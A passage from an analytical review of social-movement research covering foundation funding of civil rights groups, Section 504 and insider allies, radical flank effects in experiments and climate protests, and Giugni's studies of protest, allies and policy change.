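Jenkins and Eckert also found that funders mainly chose moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s. The grants "channelled" the movement, steering it towards the professional and moderate forms that funders were willing to pay for.

Ford's grants favoured moderate groups. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing, received far more than any other civil rights group, and by 1970 was getting just over $4 million a year. In 1966, Ford gave it $600,000 for a new headquarters and $1.5 million for housing projects. The NAACP's legal arm received $1 million that year and $1.15 million in 1969. Ford did support a more militant organisation in 1967, when it granted $475,000 to the Cleveland chapter of CORE. Herbert Haines found in his study of civil rights fundraising that other kinds of donors also preferred moderates.

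Channelling can happen even if nobody changes their mind and no funder issues instructions. If a movement has ten moderate and ten radical organisations, each with ten staff, and grants let every moderate group double its staff, moderate groups will employ 200 of the movement's 300 workers. Their share will have risen from half to two-thirds, and reporters and officials will mostly meet moderates.

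Something like this may have happened in the black movement, because Jenkins and Eckert found little sign that the money made the militants themselves more moderate. Some funders gave grants to organisations they knew were militant, apparently intending to support them. Funding also did not seem to distract the movement from the more radical agenda of Black Power.

### Section 504: a law that came before its movement

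Section 504 of the US Rehabilitation Act of 1973 does not fit easily into McAdam's sequence, in which insurgency comes first and support follows. This short provision banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money, including those in schools, hospitals, universities and public transport. It was the country's most important disability rights law until 1990.

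Richard Scotch traced the origins of Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 in *From Good Will to Civil Rights* (1984), largely by interviewing the people involved. The Act dealt mainly with job training and other services, and Senate staff worried that employers would not hire the people who completed the training. One aide fetched the wording of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the group adapted it to cover disability. Disability organisations had not campaigned for the clause, and Congress barely discussed it. President Nixon vetoed the bill twice, and disabled activists protested against the vetoes, but the dispute was over spending.

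Section 504 is an unusually clear case of insiders acting before outside pressure was strong. But the aide could copy that wording only because another movement had spent years getting it into law. The case is evidence that a cause can do without its own insurgency, at least at first, if officials can copy what another movement has won.

The clause also did little until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations explaining what it required. Lawyers in the department's Office for Civil Rights wrote a demanding draft. Secretary David Mathews declined to sign it, even after a federal court ruled in 1976 that the department had to issue regulations. His successor, Joseph Califano, said he needed time to review the draft. Disability groups feared he would weaken it, and on 5 April 1977 protesters began sit-ins at the department's offices in Washington and several other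 cities.

The Washington sit-in lasted about a day, because Califano refused to allow food in. In San Francisco, protesters stayed for more than three weeks. The mayor sent mattresses, the Black Panthers brought hot meals, and two congressmen held a hearing inside the occupied building. Califano signed the regulations on 28 April, with few changes from the draft the protesters were defending. The court ruling would probably have forced him to sign something before long, so the sit-ins more likely affected how strong the regulations were than whether there were any.

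In *Politics of Empowerment* (2019), a history of American disability policy, David Pettinicchio argues more broadly that early insiders helped to create the outsider movement that later rescued their law. In his account, members of Congress and their staff often acted as entrepreneurs for disability rights, and their laws gave disabled people something to organise around. Large-scale mobilisation came later, when officials delayed or retreated from what those laws had promised.

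### Feminists on the federal payroll

Lee Ann Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010) shows that insiders and outsiders in American feminism were often the same people. This complicates arguments about who came first, which depend on the two groups being separate. Banaszak, a political scientist, interviewed feminists who had worked for the federal government. Many had taken government jobs before the women's movement of the late 1960s had its own organisations, some because private employers would not hire women as lawyers.

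The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned sex discrimination in employment, but these women could see at work that the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did little to enforce the ban. Sonia Pressman, a lawyer at the commission, could not easily campaign against her employer. She told the writer Betty Friedan that women needed an organisation like the NAACP. Friedan and others, including women who worked in government, founded the National Organization for Women in 1966.

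In this case an insider who had found that access wasn't enough asked for a public campaign to put pressure on her own agency, much as Wolton's sympathetic politician needs supporters to fight for a bigger bill. Banaszak also found that some government employees joined protests in their own time, so government employees were not reliably the movement's cautious wing. Her evidence depends partly on memory and comes from women who stayed committed to a movement that grew. Officials who quietly gave up would be harder to find.

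### Why insiders help

A senator's aide, a foundation officer and a government lawyer may sponsor the same cause for different reasons. Some sponsors act out of conviction. Politicians may want votes, and officials and funders may hope to contain unrest by giving people a less disruptive way to pursue their aims.

A less familiar motive is rivalry among elites. In *On Power* (1945), the French political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel argued that central rulers expand their power by allying with ordinary people against the authorities in between. A medieval king wants to tax and command everyone in his realm, but the peasants owe obedience to local nobles. The peasants want relief from those nobles, so they have reason to side with the king. As the king's courts hear their complaints, the nobles lose power and the peasants come to depend directly on the king. Jouvenel thought modern states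 grew in the same way, often in the name of liberating someone.

Any of the four motives could explain the Voter Education Project, which began registering black voters in the American South in 1962. In 1961, mobs attacked the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses. The Kennedy administration then encouraged civil rights groups to concentrate on registering voters, and the Taconic and Field foundations paid for most of the work. The officials may have believed in the right to vote. They may also have expected new black voters to support Democrats, wanted fewer riots at bus stations, or hoped to weaken southern state governments that defied federal authority. One episode isn't enough to tell these motives apart, but over time they should produce different patterns.

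| Motive | Help should increase when | Help should fall away when |
|---|---|---|
| **Conviction** | A sympathiser gains a useful post, with or without protest | That person leaves |
| **Votes** | The cause could decide a close election | The seat becomes safe or voters lose interest |
| **Containment** | Disruption grows | Disruption subsides |
| **Rivalry** | The cause weakens a competing authority | The competitor gives way, or the movement turns on its sponsor |

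The Senate aides who wrote Section 504 seem to have acted from conviction, since there was little unrest to contain and few voters knew about the clause. But acting on that conviction required almost no sacrifice, because nobody had worked out how much ramps, lifts and interpreters would cost. Once the department had to consider the expense, one secretary refused to sign and the next hesitated.

Ford's papers contain unusually direct evidence of containment. A 1967 strategy paper proposed to help CORE and Martin Luther King's organisation develop "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action". In 1965 Christopher Edley, the foundation's first black programme officer, had written of reducing the role of "the man in the street". Yet Edley was pressing Ford's reluctant president to spend money on civil rights, which the foundation's staff regarded as taboo. The Rockefeller Archive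 Center suggests that he may have written with his audience in mind. If so, his memo shows which argument he expected to persuade a cautious superior, which may not have been his own reason.

Sponsors' behaviour when circumstances change is better evidence of their motives. Foundation grants to black organisations rose after protest and fell after disruption declined, as containment predicts. But share prices also collapsed in 1973 and 1974, and the foundations lost much of their wealth. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could check whether foundations cut grants to black organisations more sharply than grants to universities or orchestras. The grants to known militants fit conviction better than containment, unless the funders secretly hoped to calm the militants down.

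The Community Action Program of 1964, part of President Johnson's War on Poverty, gives Jouvenel's theory some support. Washington sent money directly to local organisations, including some run by black activists, bypassing city halls. But in 1967, after mayors complained loudly, Congress gave local governments the option of taking control of the programme, which suggests that federal politicians did not mainly want to weaken the mayors. Unlike medieval kings, many members of Congress relied on those mayors at elections.

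Sponsors' motives also affect how long their help lasts. *Organizational Issues* generalises from the civil rights case that organisations outlive the insurgency that attracted their funding, and that the funding declines once the threat has gone. A group whose sponsors mainly want calm may therefore lose its grants after helping to restore it.

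## How radical groups affect moderate ones

When sponsors pay to contain unrest, the money may go to a group that did not cause it. One organisation may block a road while another gets the grant, the meeting with the minister or the new law. The American sociologist Herbert Haines called this kind of influence between groups a radical flank effect. A movement's radical flank is the part whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its moderate organisations.

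Radical groups have a positive effect if they help moderate ones. A group with a petition looks reasonable next to people throwing stones, and officials who have to deal with somebody would rather deal with the petitioners. The effect is negative if the public blames the whole cause for what the radicals do, or if officials use the radicals as a reason to refuse everyone.

"Radical" is a relative term in this research. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines it by how legitimate a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to outside audiences. Many white Americans once considered the NAACP radical, but by the late 1960s it seemed moderate to them. Haines attributes this change to the arrival of groups that alarmed them more.

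Radical groups can help moderates gain public support, money or concessions, but a gain in one need not bring a gain in the others. A worried donor may fund an organisation that most voters have never heard of, and a minister may make concessions to a group while the public turns against its cause. The evidence on money is mostly historical, the evidence on public support is mostly experimental, and there is much less evidence on concessions.

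### Seven civil rights budgets

Haines studied the outside income that seven organisations received between 1952 and 1970 from individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, companies and government. He first published his results in 1984 and expanded them four years later in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. He ranked the organisations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, CORE and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

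The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 on, as militancy grew, according to Morgan (1990) in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book. This suggests that militancy did not discredit the whole movement among donors. The movement's total outside income increased dramatically in the 1960s, although SNCC and CORE lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

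His figures are good evidence against a general backlash among donors, but much weaker evidence that militancy caused the increase in the moderates' income. That income began to rise nine years before the Black Panthers existed, so at first only radicals like King, who had been boycotting buses, could have caused it. Donors may also have given out of sympathy rather than fear. Somebody who saw the police in Birmingham, Alabama, set dogs on peaceful marchers in 1963 might well have sent the NAACP a cheque even if no more radical groups had existed. The losses of SNCC and CORE suggest that donors told the groups apart, but some of the money may have moved from one organisation to another.

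The data also have large gaps. Morgan points out that Haines had to estimate or leave out 46 per cent of the income figures. She also notes that the seven organisations do not include the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal was supposed to have made the moderates more acceptable. With so many figures estimated or missing, Craig Jenkins, who had himself studied how foundations responded to black protest, overstated the evidence when he wrote in his endorsement of the book that Haines had shown a net benefit from radicalism "beyond a doubt".

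### Experiments with invented groups

Another problem with historical data of this kind is that the moderates' success may cause the radicalism, as when a group turns to radical tactics because a moderate rival is winning all the attention. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented groups. In two online experiments, 2,772 participants each read about one organisation and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everybody. The first organisation had either moderate or radical aims and used either moderate or radical tactics.

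The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The radical aim was to end all human use of animals, and the radical tactics included dousing meat trucks in blood and entrails. The second, with 1,656 people, was about climate change, and the radicals threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel employees. Simpson and colleagues preregistered the second experiment, meaning they published their predictions and methods before collecting data.

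| | First group uses moderate tactics | First group uses radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate group, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate group, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Support for the first group itself, animal rights (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |

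Support for the moderates rose in both experiments, but only by about 0.14 standard deviations. A random person who had read about radical tactics would have about a 54 per cent chance of being more supportive of the moderates than a random person who had not. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Support for the movements' broader goals, including climate policies, did not measurably change.

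Radical aims had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people find tactics more informative than stated aims because actions have already happened, whereas a group can word its mission statement however it likes. In the first experiment, though, nearly all of the moderates' gain from the other group's radical tactics came when that group's aims were moderate. Support rose from 4.90 to 5.32 in that case, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when the aims were also radical. This difference in gains was not statistically significant in either experiment, but it would matter if it were real, because radical groups usually have both radical aims and radical tactics.

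Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. People who had read about radical tactics saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and therefore supported them more. The researchers acknowledge that their design favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time in between, a bad impression of the radical group might have worsened participants' view of the moderate one.

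Later experiments have given conflicting results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank* (2024), had participants read fake newspaper articles. In one study, of 485 people reading about a campaign for greener university catering, a violent flank increased support for the moderate group. In another, of 455 people reading about a campaign against fracking, the main result was that the radicals lost support. People who sympathised with that cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

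The moderates' gain in the catering study was large, from 3.36 to 4.12 on a 7-point scale, or half a standard deviation. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated this study with 127 Americans and found an effect of only 0.03 standard deviations. With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.35 in either direction, so Kane's result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.5 but compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. An experiment would need about 1,600 people to detect an effect that small reliably.

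*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment with a large sample of 8,001 French people. Participants learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme protests. Support for a more moderate climate group did not increase.

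This is the best experimental evidence of harm to the cause itself, but it conflicts with two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They found that extreme protests alienated people from the protesters, but found no evidence of damage to the wider movement. With samples of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, they could easily have missed a small effect.

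Some of the disagreement may come from what the moderates say about the radicals. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, compared a moderate climate group that distanced itself from radicals with one that endorsed them. The radical flank increased support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves. British organisations that stay away from Extinction Rebellion to protect their reputations may therefore be benefiting from the group. Moderates can also say nothing about the radicals, and those who did so in the American experiments still gained a little.

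### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and support for its goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents the rise in support for the goals as 2.02 million new supporters of the organisation itself. The fund gives money to disruptive groups, including Just Stop Oil.

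The United Nations climate summit COP27 opened the day before the blockade, so the rise in support for Friends of the Earth is weak evidence on its own that the blockade had an effect. Comparing individuals gives better evidence. Support grew more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more, although the relationship was weak. On the survey's scales, average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Awareness would therefore account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or a third of it. This estimate is uncertain because people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both the blockade and the summit.

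Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but this could easily be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation. Greater awareness was associated with more support among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less support among those who did not.

A German study, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer political split. It used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, the youth climate movement. It then compared how these attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked traffic, with how they changed after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

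In comments at left-leaning outlets, every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous month raised the odds of a more favourable view of the moderate Fridays for Future by 7 per cent, while ten articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10 per cent. At right-leaning outlets, coverage of Last Generation lowered the odds by 5 per cent and coverage of Fridays for Future raised them by 4 per cent. The pattern on the left did not last, and over longer periods coverage of Last Generation was associated with a smaller improvement in attitudes there than coverage of Fridays for Future was. People who comment on news sites are not typical voters, and Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Still, an average across the whole public could hide opposite reactions on the left and right.

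Radicals can also draw attention away from moderates. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, counted mentions of climate groups in the British press. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had moved away from disruption, held a march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. Just Stop Oil's actions that month still got more coverage. Moderates whom few people hear about can hardly benefit from a comparison with radicals.

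### Who receives the concession

Survey experiments measure what people think of an organisation shortly after reading about it, so they cannot show that a radical flank changes laws. Legislators vote on policies, and support for policies stayed the same or fell in these experiments. The experiments also leave out ministers, police and opposing parties, whose reactions affect what happens to a bill. They could therefore understate a radical flank's effect as well as overstate it, because officials may give way to stop a disruption that the public hates.

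Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disruption does a minister 5 units of harm, that granting the moderates' demand would do her 3, and that granting the radicals' demand would do her 10. Without the disruption, she has no reason to concede anything. If she can negotiate only with the radicals, she refuses, because their demand would harm her more than the disruption does. If there is also a moderate group, she can accept 3 units of harm to avoid 5. But this works only if conceding to the moderates ends most of the disruption. If it ends half, she would be accepting 3 units of harm to avoid 2.5. And if using the police to end the disruption would do her only 2 units of harm, she will call the police.

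Haines thought that the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 followed this pattern. According to Morgan's summary of his argument, Congress passed them during a crisis in which many black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual, legal methods. Yet the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protection for black voters. The argument is plausible, but these organisations had also been building support for their demands for decades. In a broader comparison of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns with aims such as overthrowing a government, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) found that having an armed movement alongside did not improve a campaign's chances. However, armed groups are an extreme kind of radical flank, and a government facing demands for its overthrow has no moderate version of that demand to grant.

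Moderates who want a concession have a reason to disown radicals, since officials will not want to be seen rewarding radicals. In his letter from Birmingham jail in 1963, King distanced himself from black nationalists, but he also warned that millions of black Americans would join them if white leaders dismissed nonviolent protest. He needed the warning as well as the distance, because moderates with no influence over radicals or their potential recruits can offer officials little peace in return for a concession.

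Something similar may have happened with Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. The Labour Party also opposed new licences, and the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, and its shadow chancellor, Rachel Reeves, called the group pathetic. Labour then won the 2024 election and kept its policy of banning new licences. In March 2025, Just Stop Oil claimed victory and announced an end to its disruptive protests. Berglund and colleagues think the group made licences a more prominent issue, but that nobody can say whether the parties would have taken different positions without it.

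Just Stop Oil's unpopularity also hurt other protesters. Conservative ministers cited the group to justify new restrictions on protest, which apply to moderate groups too. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues, only 29 per cent of people favoured prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road. But in a 2024 survey, a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists, some of whom had received four or five years.

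## Whether protest changes policy without allies

Survey experiments don't produce laws, so researchers studying whether protest changes policy have to compare records of protest and policy over many years or many campaigns. Marco Giugni, a political scientist at the University of Geneva, did this for environmental, antinuclear and peace movements. He asked whether protesters get results by themselves or only when politicians or the public are already on their side.

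### Direct, indirect and joint effects

In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) distinguishes three models. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy without outside support. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when it coincides with political allies, favourable public opinion or both.

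Under both the indirect and joint models, protest needs allies to change policy, but the models differ over when those allies take up the cause. Suppose residents protest about a polluted river in 1985. If the protest persuades a senator to take up their cause in 1986 and she gets a law passed in 1987, the effect is indirect. If she had wanted the law since 1980 but got nowhere until people protested, the effect is joint. Because a joint effect depends on an ally the movement didn't create, a movement that accepts this model has a reason to save its energy for a friendly government.

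Giugni also expected some demands to be harder to win than others. Environmental protection is a domestic matter on which people broadly agree. Nuclear power is also a domestic matter, but it affects interests that governments consider vital. He expected peace movements to struggle most, because defence is a core interest of the state and foreign governments limit what any one country can do.

### Three movements in three countries

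Giugni's *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004) covers the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995, and his 2007 article details the American part. Giugni counted demonstrations, blockades and other unconventional protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*. He measured allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and by the number of public statements in which politicians supported the movement's goals. He measured public opinion with polls on environmental spending, defence spending and new nuclear plants.

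He measured policy mostly by shares of spending. For the environment, he used the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the federal budget and environmental protection's share of state budgets. For peace, he used defence's share of federal spending. For nuclear power, he used its share of electricity production and the number of construction permits for plants. He then tested whether protest in one year was related to a change in policy the next. To test for joint effects, he multiplied the measure of protest by those of allies, opinion or both.

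*The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) summarises the results for all three countries. The table below lists the countries where Giugni found an effect. Results marked "weak" passed only a looser test of statistical significance.

| Movement | Protest alone | Protest with allies | Protest with favourable opinion | Protest with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ecology** | Switzerland (weak) | United States, Switzerland (weak) | Switzerland | United States, Switzerland |
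| **Antinuclear** | Italy | Italy | United States (weak) | United States (weak) |
| **Peace** | None | None | None | None |

He had no opinion data for the Italian ecology and antinuclear movements or for the Swiss peace movement. He found no indirect effects through public opinion. He also found none through allies in the United States, the only country for which the summary reports that test.

Joint effects are more common than direct ones in this table, which is Giugni's main reason for preferring the joint-effect model. But in the column for allies, only the American ecology movement had an effect that it did not have alone. Protest by the Italian antinuclear movement and the Swiss ecology movement already had an effect when allies were left out of the calculation. The peace movements had no effect even with allies, so allies were not enough.

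### How strong the American result is

For the American ecology movement, protest alone had almost no relation to the Environmental Protection Agency's budget, with a standardised coefficient of 0.02 (0 means no relation). Protest multiplied by politicians' supportive statements had a coefficient of 0.48, which rose to 0.66 when Giugni also included public opinion. Protest multiplied by Democratic seats had a coefficient of only 0.04.

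Without protest, Democratic seats had a coefficient of 0.44 for federal spending and 0.47 for state spending. On this evidence, Democrats in Congress helped the environment whether or not anyone was demonstrating. This counts against one plausible explanation, that politicians who speak up for a cause are more reliable allies than those who only belong to the right party.

Multiplying protests by supportive statements also makes it hard to tell what protest added. If the number of protests stays at ten a year while supportive statements rise from two to twelve, the product still rises from 20 to 120. Supportive statements alone had a coefficient of 0.37, compared with 0.48 for the product. With only 20 yearly observations, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Giugni acknowledges that he left out the separate terms because including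 them would have made the estimates less precise and a significant result for the product less likely, and he advises caution about the findings.

The antinuclear result has a different problem. When protest and public opposition were high together, nuclear power's share of electricity tended to do worse the following year. But power stations take many years to build, so protest is unlikely to reduce nuclear output within one year. Giugni had tried shorter and longer gaps and reports that one year gave the best results, which makes a chance finding more likely. In the same data, greater public opposition to nuclear plants went with a rise in construction permits. Presumably opposition did not cause the rise, so some of these relationships may be trends that coincided by chance.

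For the peace movement, more protest was followed by higher defence spending. Protest probably didn't cause this either, since President Reagan was already building up the armed forces, which is why people protested. The budget is also an indirect measure of whether protesters got what they wanted. Many were campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and a government could agree to one and spend the money on tanks. Giugni therefore found only that the peace movement did not reduce defence's share of the budget, which leaves open whether it achieved anything else.

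Kolb criticises Giugni's book, among other studies, for measuring political outcomes so narrowly that it probably missed important ones. To show how much the choice of measure can matter, he cites two studies of whether the civil rights movement influenced American laws on equal employment. Paul Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no effect, while Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect. Both could be right if protest led legislators who already supported a bill to make it stronger.

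Giugni repeated his American analysis to test lobbying, which he measured by the money that political action committees, which fund election candidates, spent on behalf of the ecology and peace movements. He found no effect on policy, whether or not allies and public opinion were favourable. He acknowledges that campaign money is a crude measure of lobbying, but the result counts against reading his article as advice to replace protest with lobbying.

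### Thirty periods of strong and weak protest

Giugni and Sakura Yamasaki studied the same three countries again using qualitative comparative analysis, a method meant for small numbers of cases and for causes that work in combination. The researcher records whether each condition is present in each case, lists the combinations that occur, and removes conditions that make no difference. For example, if policy changes after strong protest without allies, both where public opinion is favourable and where it is not, the researcher removes opinion and keeps "strong protest without allies".

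The study compared 30 periods in which a movement's protest was clearly above or below its usual level, leaving out the years in between. It measured whether policy had changed two years later, or five years later for nuclear energy. On this comparison protest made no difference, as policy changed in 5 of the 14 periods of strong protest (36 per cent) and 6 of the 16 periods of weak protest (38 per cent).

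The three movements differ a great deal, however. Environmental policy changed in 3 of 4 periods of strong protest and in none of the 5 periods of weak protest. If protest were irrelevant, all three changes would fall in the strong periods only about 5 per cent of the time. Military policy changed in 1 of 6 periods of strong protest and 5 of 7 periods of weak protest, a pattern that would be almost as rare if protest were irrelevant. Nuclear energy policy changed in 1 in 4 periods, whether protest was strong or weak.

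The end of the Cold War is a more obvious reason for American military policy to change after 1989 than the quietness of American pacifists, so it would be a mistake to conclude that peace protest prevents peace. The rule for coding a case is also loose, because it requires "an obvious change in its direction" without stating that the change had to favour the movement.

### Adding allies to the count

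Giugni and Yamasaki also coded each period for allies. Combining these codes with their codes for protest gives the following counts of periods in which policy changed.

| | Strong protest | Weak protest |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies** | 1 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| **No allies** | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Contrary to the joint-effect model, strong protest was followed by change less often when movements had allies than when they didn't, and movements with allies did best when their protest was weak. In the three environmental successes, the movements protested strongly and were coded as having no allies. Yet Giugni had earlier concluded from the same data that the American ecology movement was effective because of its allies.

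The coding of allies depends too heavily on the choice of cut-off to support either conclusion. Giugni and Yamasaki took the percentage of seats held by left-leaning parties (the Democrats in the United States) and multiplied it by a measure of how many parties mattered in the legislature. A score above 127 counted as having allies. Three of the 14 periods of strong protest scored between 122 and 125, so they would count as having allies under the cut-off of 121 used elsewhere in the article. With that cut-off, policy changed in 3 of the 8 periods of strong protest with allies and 2 of the 6 without, and the apparent disadvantage of having allies disappears.

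They chose 127 partly because it produced no contradictory cases, meaning cases with the same conditions but different outcomes. This makes the results tidier, but it also means that who counted as an ally depended partly on the results.

A deeper problem is how Giugni and Yamasaki measured allies. Left-wing parties in Switzerland held 25 per cent of the seats in both 1985–86 and 1986–88. Giugni and Yamasaki scored this as no allies for the ecology movement in the first period but as allies for the peace movement in the second, because the number of parties that mattered had risen from five to six. They note that by an ally they mean a party that might support the movement. They did not count anyone who introduced a bill or argued for it in cabinet, so their analysis can't show whether movements needed insider allies of that kind.

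One study concludes that protest never brought about change by itself. But its table for the ecology movement includes two periods, Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90, when policy changed after strong protest without allies or favourable opinion. In these periods, 54 and 58 per cent of the public respectively took the environmental side, below the 63 per cent cut-off for favourable opinion. When the researchers compared movements within each country, they lowered the cut-off to 53 per cent for Switzerland and 48 per cent for the United States, so both periods counted as having public support. The study's conclusion therefore depends on counting a modest majority as support.

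The result for Italy looks cleaner, but it depends on how the two Italian successes were classified. In the table for Italy, policy changed only when protest, public opinion and allies were all present, as the joint-effect model predicts. One success scored 122 for allies, just above the cut-off of 121. The other, on nuclear energy in 1986, scored 94.5, so by the stated rule it had no allies, although the table lists it as having them.

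### Two votes on nuclear power

The history of that Italian case is more informative than its coding. Before the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, almost every Italian party supported nuclear power. Large protests followed the accident, and all the major parties except the Christian Democrats changed sides. The Christian Democrats did the same shortly before a referendum in 1987, hoping to make the vote matter less. The referendum led to a moratorium that ended Italy's nuclear programme. The movement had allies by the time policy changed, but it had gained them within about a year because of the accident, public anger and the approaching vote.

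Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1990. Giugni and Yamasaki classify this as a change with allies and public support but weak protest, and write that movements were no longer necessary. That is true of 1988 and 1989, when few people were demonstrating. But their measure of protest covers only those two years, so it leaves out the earlier protest against a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, which began in 1975 and helped make nuclear power a national issue.

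Both countries also let voters decide the question directly. A movement that can force or win a referendum depends less on allies in parliament, so neither case is a good guide to countries without referendums.

### Evidence from other campaigns

William Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. He avoided a weakness of most research on movements by not selecting groups for their success. Twenty-six of the groups gained new advantages for their constituents, and 20 of these also gained acceptance. Groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power did much worse than groups with more limited aims.

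Gamson published his data, so other sociologists could test his conclusions. They used the same groups and disagreed about what had helped them:

- Homer Steedly and John Foley, in *The Success of Protest Groups* (1979), found that having limited aims mattered most, followed by the number of alliances a group had.
- John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross, in *Protest Group Success* (1981), found that factors under a group's own control mattered more than support from third parties.
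- Jack Goldstone, in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), argued that neither organisation nor tactics made much difference. Groups with limited aims nearly always won eventually, often during a war or an economic crisis.
- Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof, in *Characteristics of Successful American Protest Groups* (1992), again stressed limited aims, along with the avoidance of internal splits.

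The four agree much more about how a group's aims affect its success than about how allies do. Fifty-three groups over nearly a century and a half may be too few to separate the effect of an ally's help from the other advantages of a well-run group with modest demands. The disagreement is a reason not to treat outside support as obviously necessary for success.

*The Outcomes of Homeless Mobilization* (2000), by the sociologists Daniel Cress and David Snow, compares campaigns that were more alike. Cress and Snow did fieldwork with 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and looked for four results: a place on official bodies, resources for the organisation, legal rights, and relief such as shelter. Like Giugni and Yamasaki, they used qualitative comparative analysis, but they knew the groups personally and could judge whether a city councillor was really helping.

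Organisations in the study succeeded in several ways. Those that got results were usually stable and could explain clearly what was wrong and what the city should do about it. Whether disruption helped depended on the political setting. This is evidence that allies affect which tactics work, but not that every successful group needed the same kind of ally. The groups were asking city governments for modest things, so a movement that wants a national law may have fewer ways to succeed.

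Under Edwin Amenta's political mediation model, whether protest can change policy without allies might depend on both the setting and the size of the demand. In this model, a movement influences policy through politicians and officials, and the pressure it needs depends on how sympathetic they already are. If a sympathetic party is in power and an agency wants the reform, the movement may need to do little more than show that it has members. If the government is indifferent or hostile, the movement has to threaten something politicians value, usually their seats. Even that may fail where elections are hardly competitive, as in much of the American South in the 1930s.

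Amenta and his colleagues developed the political mediation model by comparing the influence of the Townsend Plan, the pension movement of the 1930s, across American states. In this model, allies and pressure are partial substitutes when a movement seeks modest gains, because a movement with fewer allies can compensate by pushing harder. They are complements when it seeks far-reaching gains, which probably require both. In Giugni's joint-effect model, they are always complements. If Amenta is right, studies that mix small and large demands will produce inconsistent results about allies even with good measurements.

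A comparison of historical movements by Sentience Institute, a research group that looks for lessons for animal advocates, suggests that the order in which support arrives also matters. It found that change was more likely when credible professional groups took up a cause before the wider public did. In Britain, for example, members of parliament led the campaign against the slave trade before it became a mass movement. The comparison also found that laws can change without public support. This evidence is weak because the author compared only a few movements and scored them himself. The early British campaigners were already insiders, so their example offers little guidance to people who start without allies in parliament.

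Of these studies, only Giugni's 2007 article comes close to claiming that all movements need allies, and its data show this at most for the American ecology movement. Amenta's claim applies only to ambitious demands. Cress and Snow found several routes to success, as did Giugni and Yamasaki.

### Allies that the movement produced

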